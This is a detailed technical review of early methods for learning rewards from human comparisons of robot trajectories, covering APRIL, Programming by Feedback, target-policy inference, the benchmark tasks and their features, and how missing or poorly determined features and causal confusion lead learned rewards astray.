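The algorithm has to fit a separate pair of weight vectors for each trajectory. In an experiment on cancer treatment, Akrour and colleagues averaged over 11 trajectories per policy, so the algorithm had to fit 22 weight vectors to score one candidate policy.

The first approximation comes from work on classifiers, where Herbrich and colleagues argued that the centre of mass is close to the best single choice of w. They cited calculations for random data in which its error rate falls as 0.44/ζ, compared with 0.50/ζ for the support vector machine, where ζ is the number of examples per weight. These figures hold when ζ is large, but APRIL has far fewer answers than weights. In *Robust Bayes Point Machines*, Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell pointed out that the centre of the largest ball can be a poor choice when the version space is elongated or irregular.

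Another source of error is that F depends on the lengths of the comparison differences as well as their directions. In the driving example, drive B splits the version space almost evenly, into 31 and 32 degrees. Without slack, w⁺ is about (1.36, −1.18) with F = 1.63, and w⁻ is (1, −2.6) with F = 3.88. Using 1/F as a relative probability gives about 70 percent to W⁺ and 30 percent to W⁻. If we first scale all the differences to the same length, the estimate is close to 50 percent each. Equal lengths are also necessary for the support vector machine's solution to be exactly the centre of the largest ball.

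Akrour and colleagues tested the criterion on an artificial problem with 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. They drew a true w at random and generated 1,000 random points to stand in for trajectories. In each round the algorithm picked the point with the highest approximate criterion, and a simulated expert compared it with the best point so far. They measured success by the true score of the best point, averaged over 101 runs. For reference, they estimated the expected utility of selection from 10,000 sampled weight vectors.

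The approximation performed well against this reference but gradually worsened as the number of dimensions rose. Akrour and colleagues attributed the decline to the distance between the two kinds of centre, which grows with the dimension. But the reference also deteriorates, because 10,000 samples cover a space of 100 dimensions much more thinly than one of 10. A close match at 100 dimensions is therefore weaker evidence. Picking points at random also caught up as the dimension rose. A simple rule that picked the point with the largest single coordinate did surprisingly well in the early rounds with few dimensions, but worse with many. The test was easier than using APRIL on a robot, because the simulated expert made no mistakes and the algorithm chose from a fixed list instead of searching for a policy.

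### Programming by Feedback: allowing for mistakes

APRIL does not model how often the expert makes mistakes. With fewer answers than features, some w will nearly always fit all the expert's answers, including the wrong ones. A wrong answer can therefore remove the true w from the version space without causing a contradiction. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) replaced the version space with a posterior distribution, which gives every direction of w a probability given the answers. A wrong answer then makes the true w less probable but rarely rules it out.

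Their noise model has a competence threshold δ. Let z = w · (y − y′) be the lead of trajectory y over y′ under the person's true weights. If the lead is larger than δ, the person always prefers the better trajectory. If it is smaller, the probability of preferring y rises in a straight line from 0 at z = −δ to 1 at z = δ:

P(y preferred to y′) = ½ + z/(2δ).

A smaller δ means a more competent person. With δ = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.55 and a lead of 0.5 gives 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a mistake is always possible, however large the lead.

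The algorithm doesn't know δ, so it treats δ as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over δ gives

P(y preferred to y′) = ½ + (z/(2M)) · (1 + ln(M/|z|)),

with z limited to the range from −M to M. For M = 1, a lead of 0.1 now gives 0.67 and a lead of 0.5 gives 0.92, because the person may be more competent than the worst case. Starting from a uniform distribution over directions, the posterior probability of w is proportional to the product of these probabilities over all the answers.

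In the driving example with M = 2, w = (0.6, −0.8) fits all three answers. The vector w = (1, 0), which gives lane departures no weight, contradicts the third answer, so the version space excludes it. The likelihood products are about 0.75 for the first vector and 0.065 for the second. The posterior therefore makes the first about 11 times as probable as the second, and a few more answers could reverse the order.

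The algorithm assumes a new δ for every answer. Akrour and colleagues also considered a single fixed δ, but with that assumption one unusually large mistake could prevent the algorithm from ever finding the right weights. Assuming a new δ each time is more cautious and may slow learning down. It also suits cases in which the person's preferences change or several people take turns answering.

*Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, tests an earlier version of the method on a small wheeled robot and uses sampling to compute with the posterior. The algorithm samples many random directions, 50,000 in the robot experiment, and weights each in proportion to its posterior probability. It then approximates an average over w by a weighted average over the samples. In larger problems, a few samples have most of the weight after many answers, so the algorithm draws a new set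 from the more probable regions. It does not need a support vector machine, so it avoids both of APRIL's approximations but introduces sampling error.

The algorithm still chooses what to show by expected utility of selection, as if the next answer were certain to be correct. Akrour and colleagues proved that this simplification misstates the criterion by at most about M/19.6, or 5 percent of M. The error is small because the person is unlikely to misjudge very unequal trajectories, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal ones loses little utility. The expected loss is greatest when the utilities differ by about 0.28M, where the person errs 18 percent of the time.

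The estimate of competence also affects how many mistakes the person makes. In a simulated grid world, when the algorithm assumed too large an M, it learned more slowly from each answer and kept showing poor trajectories. These are hard to tell apart, so users made more mistakes.

### Searching for a policy under uncertain weights

The expected utility of selection contains a maximum, which makes it nonlinear in u, so standard reinforcement learning can't maximise it directly. Akrour and colleagues replaced it with a series of linear problems. The algorithm draws one w from the posterior and finds the best policy for it. It then averages all the weight vectors under which this policy beats the best trajectory so far, finds the best policy for that average, and repeats. Akrour and colleagues proved that the expected utility of selection, computed for the policy's average behaviour, never falls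 from one round to the next.

Suppose the first policy found is drive B, which goes 1.6 kilometres farther with one more departure. If we ignore noise, B scores higher under weights that make one departure equivalent to losing between 0.5 and 1.6 kilometres. The next policy is the best one for the average of those weights, and its expected reward over them may be higher than B's.

Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward w · φ(s), so the designer can use any method that suits the task. Akrour and colleagues used policy iteration for the grid world and a black-box search over network parameters for the bicycle. The averaging is simple because the average of many linear rewards is the linear reward with their average weights. Neural-network rewards can also be averaged, but in general a single vector of k numbers can't describe the result.

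The series can end at a policy that is only locally best, so the algorithm restarts it ten times with different draws of w. Each series took fewer than ten rounds, so the algorithm solved up to about 100 reinforcement learning problems before each question. For the small benchmark tasks, a complete run still took less than a minute. Such a search is impractical with neural networks that train for hours or days, and Akrour listed having to solve a reinforcement learning problem between questions as one of the difficulties of extending the approach to deep learning. The early algorithms therefore needed few questions partly because they could solve small tasks quickly, and not only because the reward was linear.

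### Inferring a target policy instead

Not every early method for learning from comparisons used a linear reward. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assumed in 2012 that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like it. Their policies are log-linear in features. Each action a has its own vector θ_a, and the policy chooses a in state s with probability

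P(a | s) = exp(φ(s) · θ_a) / Σ_b exp(φ(s) · θ_b).

The features here set the probabilities of actions. They do not enter a reward. To score a clip, the model imagines the target policy starting from the same state, and measures the distance between the two clips by adding up the differences in state and action at each time step. The score of a clip depends on its average distance d from the clips that the target policy would produce. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

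Φ( (d(B) − d(A)) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the noise. If A is on average 2 units away from the target's behaviour and B is 3 units away, then with σ = 1 the person prefers A with probability 0.84.

Wilson and colleagues' distance adds up over time steps, but it is not a weighted sum of features with unknown weights. This matters when some aspect of the behaviour is irrelevant to the person. If the target policy keeps to the right lane but the driver cares only about speed, a linear reward can learn a weight of zero for the lane. The distance counts all differences in state in a fixed way, so it penalises a clip in the left lane for its position whatever the driver answers. Wilson and colleagues noted that a designer could substitute a more sophisticated distance.

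When the unknown parameters belong to the policy, an answer is no longer a linear inequality in them, so the policies that fit the answers need not form a single convex region. Wilson and colleagues observed that the posterior could have several separate peaks. They sampled from it using its gradient, which they could estimate only by simulating each candidate policy from the starting state of each clip. Akrour and colleagues objected to how much simulation this required. With a linear reward, checking a new w against an old comparison takes one dot product.

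Wilson and colleagues chose questions in two ways. In the first, the algorithm draws two policies from the posterior, runs both from the same state, and shows the clips to the expert if they differ enough. In the second, it generates many such pairs and picks the one whose answer would change the posterior most on average. The second method was slightly better in most of their tests but about ten times slower. Both methods choose questions to identify the target policy, whereas APRIL chooses them to find a good trajectory and learns about w only as a by-product.

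Their questions were easier for the expert, who in most tasks compared clips of 10 to 20 time steps instead of whole runs, but the designer had to supply a simulator and a distribution of useful starting states. In the bicycle task, for instance, they started clips only from nearly balanced positions, because most other positions led to a fall under any policy.

A log-linear policy also has more parameters than a linear reward over the same features, because it needs a weight vector for every action. For the bicycle task, 20 features and five actions gave 100 parameters. Akrour and colleagues estimated that scoring trajectories instead cut the number of parameters by a factor of five, which they gave as the reason their method needed fewer questions on this task.

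## On which tasks did it work, and with what features?

Between 2011 and 2014 Akrour and colleagues tried their algorithms on ten small control tasks, most of which took 30 comparisons or fewer. In nearly every case a computer program judged the runs instead of a person. "Simulated" in the table means that a program compared the runs using a measure of success hidden from the learner. Rows without a name come from Akrour and colleagues. The last column gives the number of runs the expert ranked for the 2011 tasks, and the number of comparisons for the others.

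| Task | State or sensor readings | Features | Who compared | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 grid (2011) | 16 cells | Visits to each cell | Simulated | About 30 |
| Maze robot (2011) | 8 infrared readings | Clusters of sensor and motor readings, under 1,000 | Simulated | 39 |
| Two coordinated robots (2011) | 8 infrared readings each | Clusters, as in the maze | Simulated | About a tenth as many as without a learned score |
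| Mountain car (2012) | 2 variables | Clusters | Simulated | About 15 |
| Cancer dosing (2012) | 2 variables | Clusters | Simulated | About 15 |
| Docking robot (2013) | 16 hand-defined states | Discounted time in each state | The researchers | 5 |
| 5-by-5 grid (2014) | 25 cells | Time in each cell | Simulated | 30 |
| Nao humanoid (2014) | 13 or 20 states | Time in each state | Not specified | 10 or 24 |
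| Cart-pole (2014) | 2 variables | 9 Gaussian bumps | Simulated | 2 |
| Bicycle (2014) | 4 variables | Not listed, probably 20 | Simulated | 15 |
| Acrobot, Wilson and colleagues | 4 variables | The 4 variables | Simulated | 25 |
| Mountain car, Wilson and colleagues | 2 variables | 8 polynomial terms | Simulated | About 50 |
| Cart-pole, Wilson and colleagues | 4 variables | The 4 variables | Simulated | About 15 |
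| Bicycle, Wilson and colleagues | 4 variables | 20 | Simulated | About 20 |

### The maze and the two robots

The 2011 robots were simulated in Roborobo. Each had two motors and eight infrared sensors with a 6-centimetre range. In the maze, a run lasted 2,000 time steps, and a robot taking the right route needed about 1,000. The simulated expert preferred the run that came closer to the goal or, if both reached it, the one that reached it sooner. It counted two runs as tied if they differed by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps.

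Akrour and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search that had no learned score and relied on the expert to rank every candidate. It needed 140 demonstrations, compared with 39 for the robot that used the learned score. The score saved time for the expert but not for the robot, which made about 2,600 runs on its own and used the score to discard the unpromising ones. Novelty search, which ignores the expert and looks for behaviour unlike anything tried before, did worse than both.

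In the other robot task, two robots with the same controller had to explore an arena together. The simulated expert counted the distinct floor tiles that either robot visited while the two were less than 100 units apart. With most controllers, the robots wander and so seldom meet, and they can hardly distinguish another robot from an obstacle with their sensors. The search with the learned score still needed only about a tenth as many rankings as the search without it.

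On the smallest task, the learned score led to more optimal policies but not to an earlier first success. A robot had to cross a 4-by-4 grid from corner to corner and stay there. Novelty search found its first optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, and preference learning at about the 30th. Within the first 100 demonstrations, preference learning found about 25 optimal policies and novelty search found two. The grid allows 4¹⁶ policies, about 4.3 billion, but in runs of 16 steps they produce only 6,334 different feature vectors, few enough that a search that simply tries new behaviour can do well.

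### Mountain car and cancer treatment

APRIL's two tasks each have two state variables. In the mountain car task, these are the car's position and speed, and the simulated expert preferred the run that reached the hilltop soonest or, if none reached it, came closest within 1,000 steps. In the cancer task, they are the patient's tumour size and the toxicity of the treatment, and the policy sets a drug dose between 0 and 1 each month for a year. Without random noise, a full dose in the first month shrinks the tumour from 1.3 to 0.7 but raises toxicity from 0 to 0.73. The simulated expert preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Patients could also die at random during treatment.

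Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning. APRIL matched it after about 15 comparisons on both tasks, whereas inverse reinforcement learning had found an optimal policy after about 7 iterations on the mountain car and 2 on the cancer task. These counts are not directly comparable, because inverse reinforcement learning started from an expert's demonstration and then required only computation, while APRIL started with no demonstration and received one bit per comparison. For someone who can supply a good demonstration, inverse reinforcement learning took less effort here. CMA-ES, a standard search method that does not learn a model of the expert, did not catch up on either task within the number of iterations tested.

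### The tasks of 2014

In the 5-by-5 grid, the agent started in the centre and had to reach a corner. Each move failed half the time. The agent estimated the effects of its actions from 1,000 random steps and then needed 30 comparisons to learn the target behaviour.

The Nao humanoid robot had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, by choosing among three actions. It needed 10 comparisons with 13 states, where the shortest successful run took five actions, and 24 with 20 states, where the shortest took ten. *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) gave 12 and 25 for the same experiment. Each figure is an average over only five runs, so the small discrepancy matters little.

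In the cart-pole task, a moving cart balances a pole, and the state was the pole's angle and angular velocity. The simulated expert preferred the run in which the pole stayed up longer. Two comparisons were enough on average, however many mistakes the expert made. But the learner had already used 33,000 recorded steps to estimate how the cart and pole move. The comparisons were needed only to identify the goal, and two answers can distinguish at most four possibilities.

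The bicycle task had the largest state of the continuous tasks, made up of the angles of the bicycle and its handlebars and how fast each was changing. The controller was a neural network with 210 weights that set the torque on the handlebars and the rider's displacement on the saddle. Controllers tended either to let the bicycle fall within 300 time steps or to keep it up for the full 30,000. The true score was 1 minus the squared angle of the bicycle, averaged over the run. At the least noisy setting reported, Akrour and colleagues needed 15 comparisons, and the results worsened gradually as the simulated expert made more mistakes.

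Their paper does not list the bicycle's features. Their method used about a fifth as many parameters as Wilson and colleagues' method, which implies about 20 features. If the squared angle was one of them, a weight on that feature alone would have been enough to express the goal.

### How the results compare with Wilson and colleagues'

Akrour and colleagues reported that Wilson and colleagues' method needed about 15 queries on the cart-pole and about 20 on the bicycle, and concluded that their own method needed fewer. The comparison is loose, especially for the cart-pole. Wilson and colleagues' version also required the cart to stay within bounds and near the middle of its track, and its state had four variables instead of two. Their expert also saw much less in each comparison, since a cart-pole clip lasted 20 steps, while Akrour and colleagues' runs lasted up to 3,000.

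The difference is even larger for the bicycle. Twenty pairs of 300-step clips total 12,000 steps, while one successful run in Akrour and colleagues' experiment lasts 30,000 steps, or several minutes of riding. Counting comparisons therefore favours the method that shows whole runs, although measuring a person's viewing time would favour the clips.

Wilson and colleagues also tested an acrobot, a two-link robot that hangs from a bar and has to swing up into a handstand. For this task, 25 randomly chosen queries were enough. On the mountain car, the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match the result of 50 chosen by the algorithm, because many different policies moved the car in nearly the same way and comparing two of them gave the learner little information. On the bicycle, the choice of query hardly mattered, because a poor policy is easy to recognise in clips that start near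 balance.

Wilson and colleagues did not use a linear reward, yet their system learned the same small tasks from a few dozen comparisons. The small number of comparisons is therefore due at least as much to the tasks as to the linear form of the reward.

### What the simulated experts leave untested

A program can distinguish two failures that would look equally bad to a person. In the maze, for example, it could detect which of two lost robots had come 60 units closer to the goal. This matters most early on, when nearly every run fails. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag noted in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that an expert must distinguish bad behaviour from very bad behaviour. Otherwise everything short of the target looks the same, and the robot has to find the target by luck.

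In the 2014 *Programming by Feedback* experiments, the simulated expert made mistakes according to the noise model that the learner assumed. The learner sometimes misjudged how large the mistakes could be, but it always had the right kind of model. Christiano and colleagues made a similar criticism of Wilson and colleagues, whose simulated answers came from the same Bayesian model that the learner used, and thought it unclear whether that method would work with real people.

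The clearest test with people is a 2013 docking experiment in which a small wheeled robot, the e-puck, had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on. The researchers themselves were the experts. After each run of 80 time steps, the expert touched the robot's front sensors to rate the run better than the best so far, or its rear sensors to rate it worse. In all five repetitions, the robot reached its goal after five ratings.

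In one of the five runs, the expert answered the third question wrongly. The weight on "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, and the robot's best policy went wrong, but it recovered after one more answer. Akrour and colleagues had given the robot a table of how its actions changed its state, and they described the task as easy because the robot could reach the target without ever losing sight of it. The experts were the algorithm's designers, so the runs show that the method can work with people, but not how many questions an untrained person would need on a harder task.

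*Programming by Feedback* does not say who judged the Nao's runs. A poster by Akrour and colleagues says that the training took place on the real robot and that all the experts, including the researchers, made mistakes.

### Preferences that no weights could match

Most of the simulated experts did not judge runs by a weighted sum of the learner's features. The cancer expert looked only at the patient's final condition, but APRIL's features were the shares of time spent in each cluster. A patient who is ill for six months and then healthy for six can have the same shares as one who is healthy first and then ill. The expert would prefer the first patient's treatment, but with identical shares a linear model gives both treatments the same score, whatever its weights. Similarly, the number of distinct tiles visited in the two-robot task is not a sum over time steps, because a second visit to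 a tile adds nothing to the count.

The algorithms succeeded anyway because they only had to rank the runs that the robot produced, and in small tasks different signs of success tend to occur together. Every simulated patient started with a tumour, so a patient who spent much of the year with little tumour and little toxicity had probably also finished the year that way. These results support using the linear score to guide search, but they are weaker evidence that the expert's preferences were additive and linear.

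On the 5-by-5 grid in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the simulated expert preferred the run that reached the target first and gave no credit for staying there. After 60 comparisons, only 75 percent of the learning runs had produced the target behaviour. Akrour and colleagues thought that this preference had led the agent to keep exploring, and that the expert should have favoured runs that stayed at the target longer.

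They also blamed their small, fixed sample of candidate weight vectors. In the later experiments they drew new samples when needed and replaced the expert with one whose preferences were exactly linear in the time spent in each cell. The agent then needed 30 comparisons. Because they made both changes at once, we can't attribute the improvement to the better match alone.

### Were the features hand-coded?

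APRIL did not use hand-coded features, although Christiano and colleagues applied that phrase to the systems of 2012 and 2014. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues had ruled out what they called "informed features", such as the robot's distance from a target, because they wanted to train robots without a simulator. A robot in a swarm cannot look up its own position or that of its neighbours, so it can record only what its sensors measure and what its motors do.

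They made features by clustering these records. At each time step, the robot compares its current readings with the centre of every cluster. If the readings differ from each centre by more than 0.45 in at least one sensor or motor, they become the centre of a new cluster. Suppose there are only two readings and one cluster, centred at (0.2, 0.5). The readings (0.5, 0.6) fall within that cluster because they differ from its centre by 0.3 and 0.1, both less than 0.45. The readings (0.9, 0.5) start a new cluster because the first differs by 0.7.

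Akrour and colleagues contrasted these features with those of inverse reinforcement learning, which people define from prior knowledge. APRIL makes its features in the same general way as the former, and Akrour and colleagues stated that the representation "does not require any domain knowledge". A person still chooses the sensors and the threshold of 0.45, but nobody tells the robot which readings matter for the task. A smaller threshold produces more clusters.

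Clusters of this kind can miss what the expert is judging. In the maze, the infrared sensors cannot distinguish between places more than 6 centimetres from a wall, so no cluster can represent a single place in the open. The score could only favour kinds of behaviour that tended to bring the robot closer to the goal.

The features in the 2014 tasks were hand-coded in a loose sense. The grid cells and Gaussian bumps are generic, but a person had prepared the states they describe. The cart-pole's features, for instance, covered the pole's angle and angular velocity but not the cart's position, so no choice of weights could reward keeping the cart in the middle of its track, which was part of the task in Wilson and colleagues' version.

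Of the systems that Akrour and colleagues built, the docking robot came closest to using hand-coded features in the strict sense. They sorted its camera images into 15 states, which combined five distances from the target's lights with three directions, and added a sixteenth state for "nothing in sight". In 2011, they had given distance from the target as their example of a feature that a robot could not have. The robot needed only five answers, though the task was also easy in other ways.

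Otherwise, hand-coded features were used mainly in inverse reinforcement learning and the robotics that grew out of it. Abbeel and Ng's driving features are typical. The 2011 paper's further examples are a vehicle's average speed and the number of times it leaves the road. It notes that designers often supplied the sign of each weight too, since a vehicle should go fast and rarely leave the road. The learner would then need the comparisons only to determine how much each feature counts.

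Wilson and colleagues used the state variables themselves as features for the acrobot and the cart-pole. For the mountain car they used products and powers of position and speed, and for the bicycle they borrowed 20 features from earlier work. Christiano and colleagues' description of these policies as linear in hand-coded features therefore needs some qualification.

Christiano and colleagues are otherwise right that the reward was linear in the expected values of features and that the tasks were small. Their "four degrees of freedom" matches the bicycle's four state variables, although two of those are only the rates of change of the other two. Generic features are practical in tasks this small because nine bumps may be enough to cover a two-dimensional state space.

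### How much depended on the features

Learning took 30 comparisons on the 5-by-5 grid, which Akrour and colleagues called relatively slow and attributed to the features. Each cell had its own feature, so neighbouring cells were represented as no more alike than opposite corners. Learning that the cell beside the goal was good therefore gave the agent no direct information about the goal.

A better feature could have left the agent with much less to learn in this experiment. The true weight was 1 at the goal, 1/2 one step away, 1/4 two steps away, and so on down to 1/256 in the far corner. A single feature equal to 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the goal, would have expressed all 25 weights. The agent would then have had to learn only the sign of that feature's weight, which one reliable comparison could have settled. However, by writing this feature, the designer would already have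 told the agent where the goal is.

With Gaussian bumps as features, an answer about one state also affects the estimated value of its neighbours, because a state that lies between two bumps raises both features. One of the nine cart-pole bumps was centred on the upright, motionless pole, and it ended up with the highest weight. The goal therefore corresponded closely to a single feature, although the method for choosing the features was generic. If the person had wanted the pole to swing steadily from side to side, the same nine features might have worked much less well.

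Akrour and colleagues attributed the slower progress of inverse reinforcement learning on the mountain car task to "the lack of expert features". A run ends when the car reaches the top, so the features never include the top. To favour an early arrival, the reward has to give every other state a negative weight.

Giving every feature a weight of −1 favours faster runs only if the features measure total time. A run of 100 steps would then score −100 and a run of 200 steps −200. But APRIL's features are shares of time, which add up to 1, so both runs would score −1. Akrour and colleagues mentioned discounted time in each cluster as an alternative, which would preserve the difference. In the cancer task, by contrast, a good treatment keeps the patient free of tumour and toxicity for much of the time. A large weight on that one condition was probably enough, and Akrour and colleagues tentatively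 gave this as the reason inverse reinforcement learning needed only two iterations.

These explanations are plausible, but Akrour and colleagues did not test them by changing the features and repeating the experiment. APRIL needed about 15 comparisons on both the mountain car and the cancer task, so the lack of a hilltop feature did not visibly slow it down. The number of features alone does not explain the results either. The docking robot had 16 features and needed 5 comparisons, while the smaller Nao task had 13 and needed 10. The larger Nao task had more states but also needed a run twice as long, so either could account for the increase from 10 to 24 comparisons.

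The best direct evidence that the choice of features mattered comes from the 2011 maze, where a linear score over controller parameters failed. A linear score over clusters worked on the same task with the same fitting method, so the failure came from what the features described.

As a harder test, Akrour and colleagues proposed having the Nao learn to grasp a soft plastic glass. The robot has a camera but no touch sensors, so it cannot measure how hard it is squeezing. They did not know whether a person's comparisons, together with the camera, could make up for the missing touch sensors.

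## What happens when a feature the person cares about is missing?

The 2014 cart-pole learner could not have learned to keep its cart in the middle of the track from any number of comparisons, because none of its features depended on the cart's position. When a linear model lacks a feature, the fit usually doesn't show it. The algorithm shifts the missing feature's weight to whichever other features happened to vary with it. The fitted reward can then agree with every answer the person gave and still lead the agent to do the opposite of what the person wants.

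### Where the weight goes

Suppose a person judges ten-minute drives by x₁, the distance in kilometres, and x₂, the negative of the number of lane departures. The true value of a drive is x₁ + x₂, so one departure cancels one kilometre. The model has only the feature x₁ and therefore a single weight, w₁.

All the clips come from a winding road, where each extra kilometre brings two more lane departures, so x₂ = −2x₁. The true value is then x₁ − 2x₁ = −x₁, so the person prefers the shorter drive in every pair. Setting w₁ = −1 reproduces the true values exactly.

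| Drive | Distance | Lane departures | True value | Score with w₁ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding road, slow | 4 km | 8 | −4 | −4 |
| Winding road, fast | 6 km | 12 | −6 | −6 |
| Straight road, slow | 4 km | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Straight road, fast | 6 km | 0 | 6 | −6 |

On a straight road the car never leaves its lane, so x₂ is constant and the person wants to get as far as possible. But the model still ranks the shorter drive higher, and an agent that maximised the model's score would stay parked.

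If x₂ = c·x₁ in the clips, the true value is (1 + c)x₁ and the fitted weight is 1 + c. With c = 0.5, distance gets a weight of 1.5, which is too large but has the right sign. The sign is wrong only if c is below −1. Harmless correlations helped the early systems, for example in APRIL's cancer task. A correlated feature can stand in for the missing one as long as the correlation holds. But the agent searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, which may be unlike anything in the clips, and the correlation may not hold there.

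### Why more comparisons do not help

On the winding road, the person's answers give the algorithm no evidence that w₁ = −1 is wrong. If two drives differ by 1 kilometre, the Bradley–Terry probability that the person prefers the shorter one is 0.73 under both the true value and w₁ = −1. Another 10,000 comparisons from the same road would only make the learner more certain of −1. Testing the model on new comparisons from that road would not reveal the error either.

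Comparisons from the straight road conflict with the others, and a model without the feature cannot fit both. Suppose a quarter of the comparisons come from the straight road, the drives in each pair differ by 1 kilometre, and the person never makes a mistake. They then choose the shorter drive three times out of four. The best-fitting w₁ is −ln 3, or about −1.1, which gives that choice a probability of 0.75. The person therefore appears to make a mistake in a quarter of their answers. If half the comparisons came from each road, w₁ would be zero and the person would seem to answer at random.

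The weight now depends on the mix of roads, and more comparisons in the same proportions make the estimate more precise without removing that dependence. A strict version space would at least expose the conflict by becoming empty, because no w₁ is both negative and positive. A method that allows for human error, such as *Programming by Feedback*, can instead attribute the conflict to mistakes.

### A robot arm with no feature for the person

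In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) treated this apparent noise as a sign that a feature might be missing. Their seven-joint robot arm carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. It scored each path with a weighted sum of three features: the motion's efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and its closeness to the laptop.

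Bobu and colleagues assumed that people are more likely to choose better paths. A rationality constant β, like the one in *B-Pref*, sets how strong this tendency is, and a low β means nearly random choices. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with the weights, using 19 candidate weight vectors of length 1 and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If β is low for every weight vector, no combination of the features explains what the person did.

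Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. The researchers then asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature. The resulting estimate was spread over all the weight vectors at the lowest values of β, as it should have been.

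The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. When participants were in a different position relative to the robot but it still moved between the same two points, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from those paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. β stayed low, exposing the missing feature, only for participants who guided the robot around their own body but ignored the laptop.

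β can also be low when no feature is missing. When the task was to keep the cup near the table, the best path under the robot's feature dropped to the tabletop at once and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. One such demonstration did not clearly identify the goal, although all 12 demonstrations together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. They also expected detection to be harder with more flexible reward models, because some reward will usually explain any small set of inputs.

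### Corrections that teach the wrong thing

The same researchers studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. A standard learning rule changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature. But a push meant to correct one thing nearly always changes other features too. In one example, the robot's only feature was the cup's distance from the table, and a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot changed the weight on that distance, and its path began to oscillate.

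To detect such cases, Bobu and colleagues compared the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Their estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes, and the robot learns less from a push when β is lower. For example, if the height of the cup is the only known feature, a push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways has a squared size of 10. A push of 1 unit straight down changes the height by the same amount and has a squared size of 1, so the difference is 9. If the sideways part is only 0.5, the difference is 0.25 and β is 36 times as high.

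In one study, 12 participants pushed a robot to correct it when it carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. Sometimes the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those cases, robots that estimated β ended with paths significantly closer to the intended one than robots that gave every push full weight. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robots that estimated β, but did not rate them as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because estimating β stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't give it the missing feature.

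### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) added a way for the person to teach the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. To teach closeness to a laptop, for instance, the person places the arm above the laptop and then moves it steadily away. Each state in the trace should express the feature less than all the states before it, so an average trace of 39 states provides 741 ordered pairs.

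A small neural network learns from these pairs to turn the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects into a number between 0 and 1. The robot adds this number to its list of features with a starting weight of zero, then uses the original correction to adjust the weight. The reward is still a weighted sum of features.

The researchers compared learning from feature traces with training a neural network on whole demonstrations to learn the reward. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. Twelve people then taught features to a simulated arm. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

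The participants had an easier task than a real user would, because the researchers told them which feature to teach. Most also had a technical background. Someone at home would first have to work out which feature the robot was missing, and might not know how to demonstrate an abstract one such as comfort. The network was also prone to learning spurious correlations, so the researchers trained it on positions or orientations, but not both. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases without a correction, where the person teaches each feature separately before teaching the reward.

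### Present but poorly determined

The learned weights can be wrong even when no feature is missing. Suppose the driving model has both x₁ and x₂, but all the clips still come from the winding road. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ − 2w₂)x₁, so the answers can determine only that w₁ − 2w₂ = −1. The true weights (1, 1) satisfy this equation, but so do (−1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.4). The last is the shortest solution, so an algorithm that penalizes large weights would return it, and the agent would again stay parked on the straight road.

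With x₂ in the model, one comparison from the straight road is enough to correct the sign of w₁. If the person prefers the longer drive there, w₁ must be positive, and many weight vectors satisfy both this condition and the one from the earlier answers. Without x₂, the same answer would have contradicted the earlier ones. The right data can therefore correct a poorly determined weight, but cannot make up for a missing feature.

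Causal confusion occurs when a learner attributes a preference to something that merely accompanied its cause. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with neural-network reward models and simulated robots. The models' inputs contained everything needed to compute the true reward, and a program used that reward to generate the preferences. The training data had 52,326 comparisons, one for each pair of 324 runs.

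| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the better one, so the problem was the reward, not the policy search. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth predicted the preferences well. But this difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

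In the feeding task, success rose from 5.7 percent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 percent with 7,140, but even the full set reached only 60.3 percent. Success in the other two tasks never exceeded 10 percent. All the comparisons came from runs of an expert policy with varying amounts of random action.

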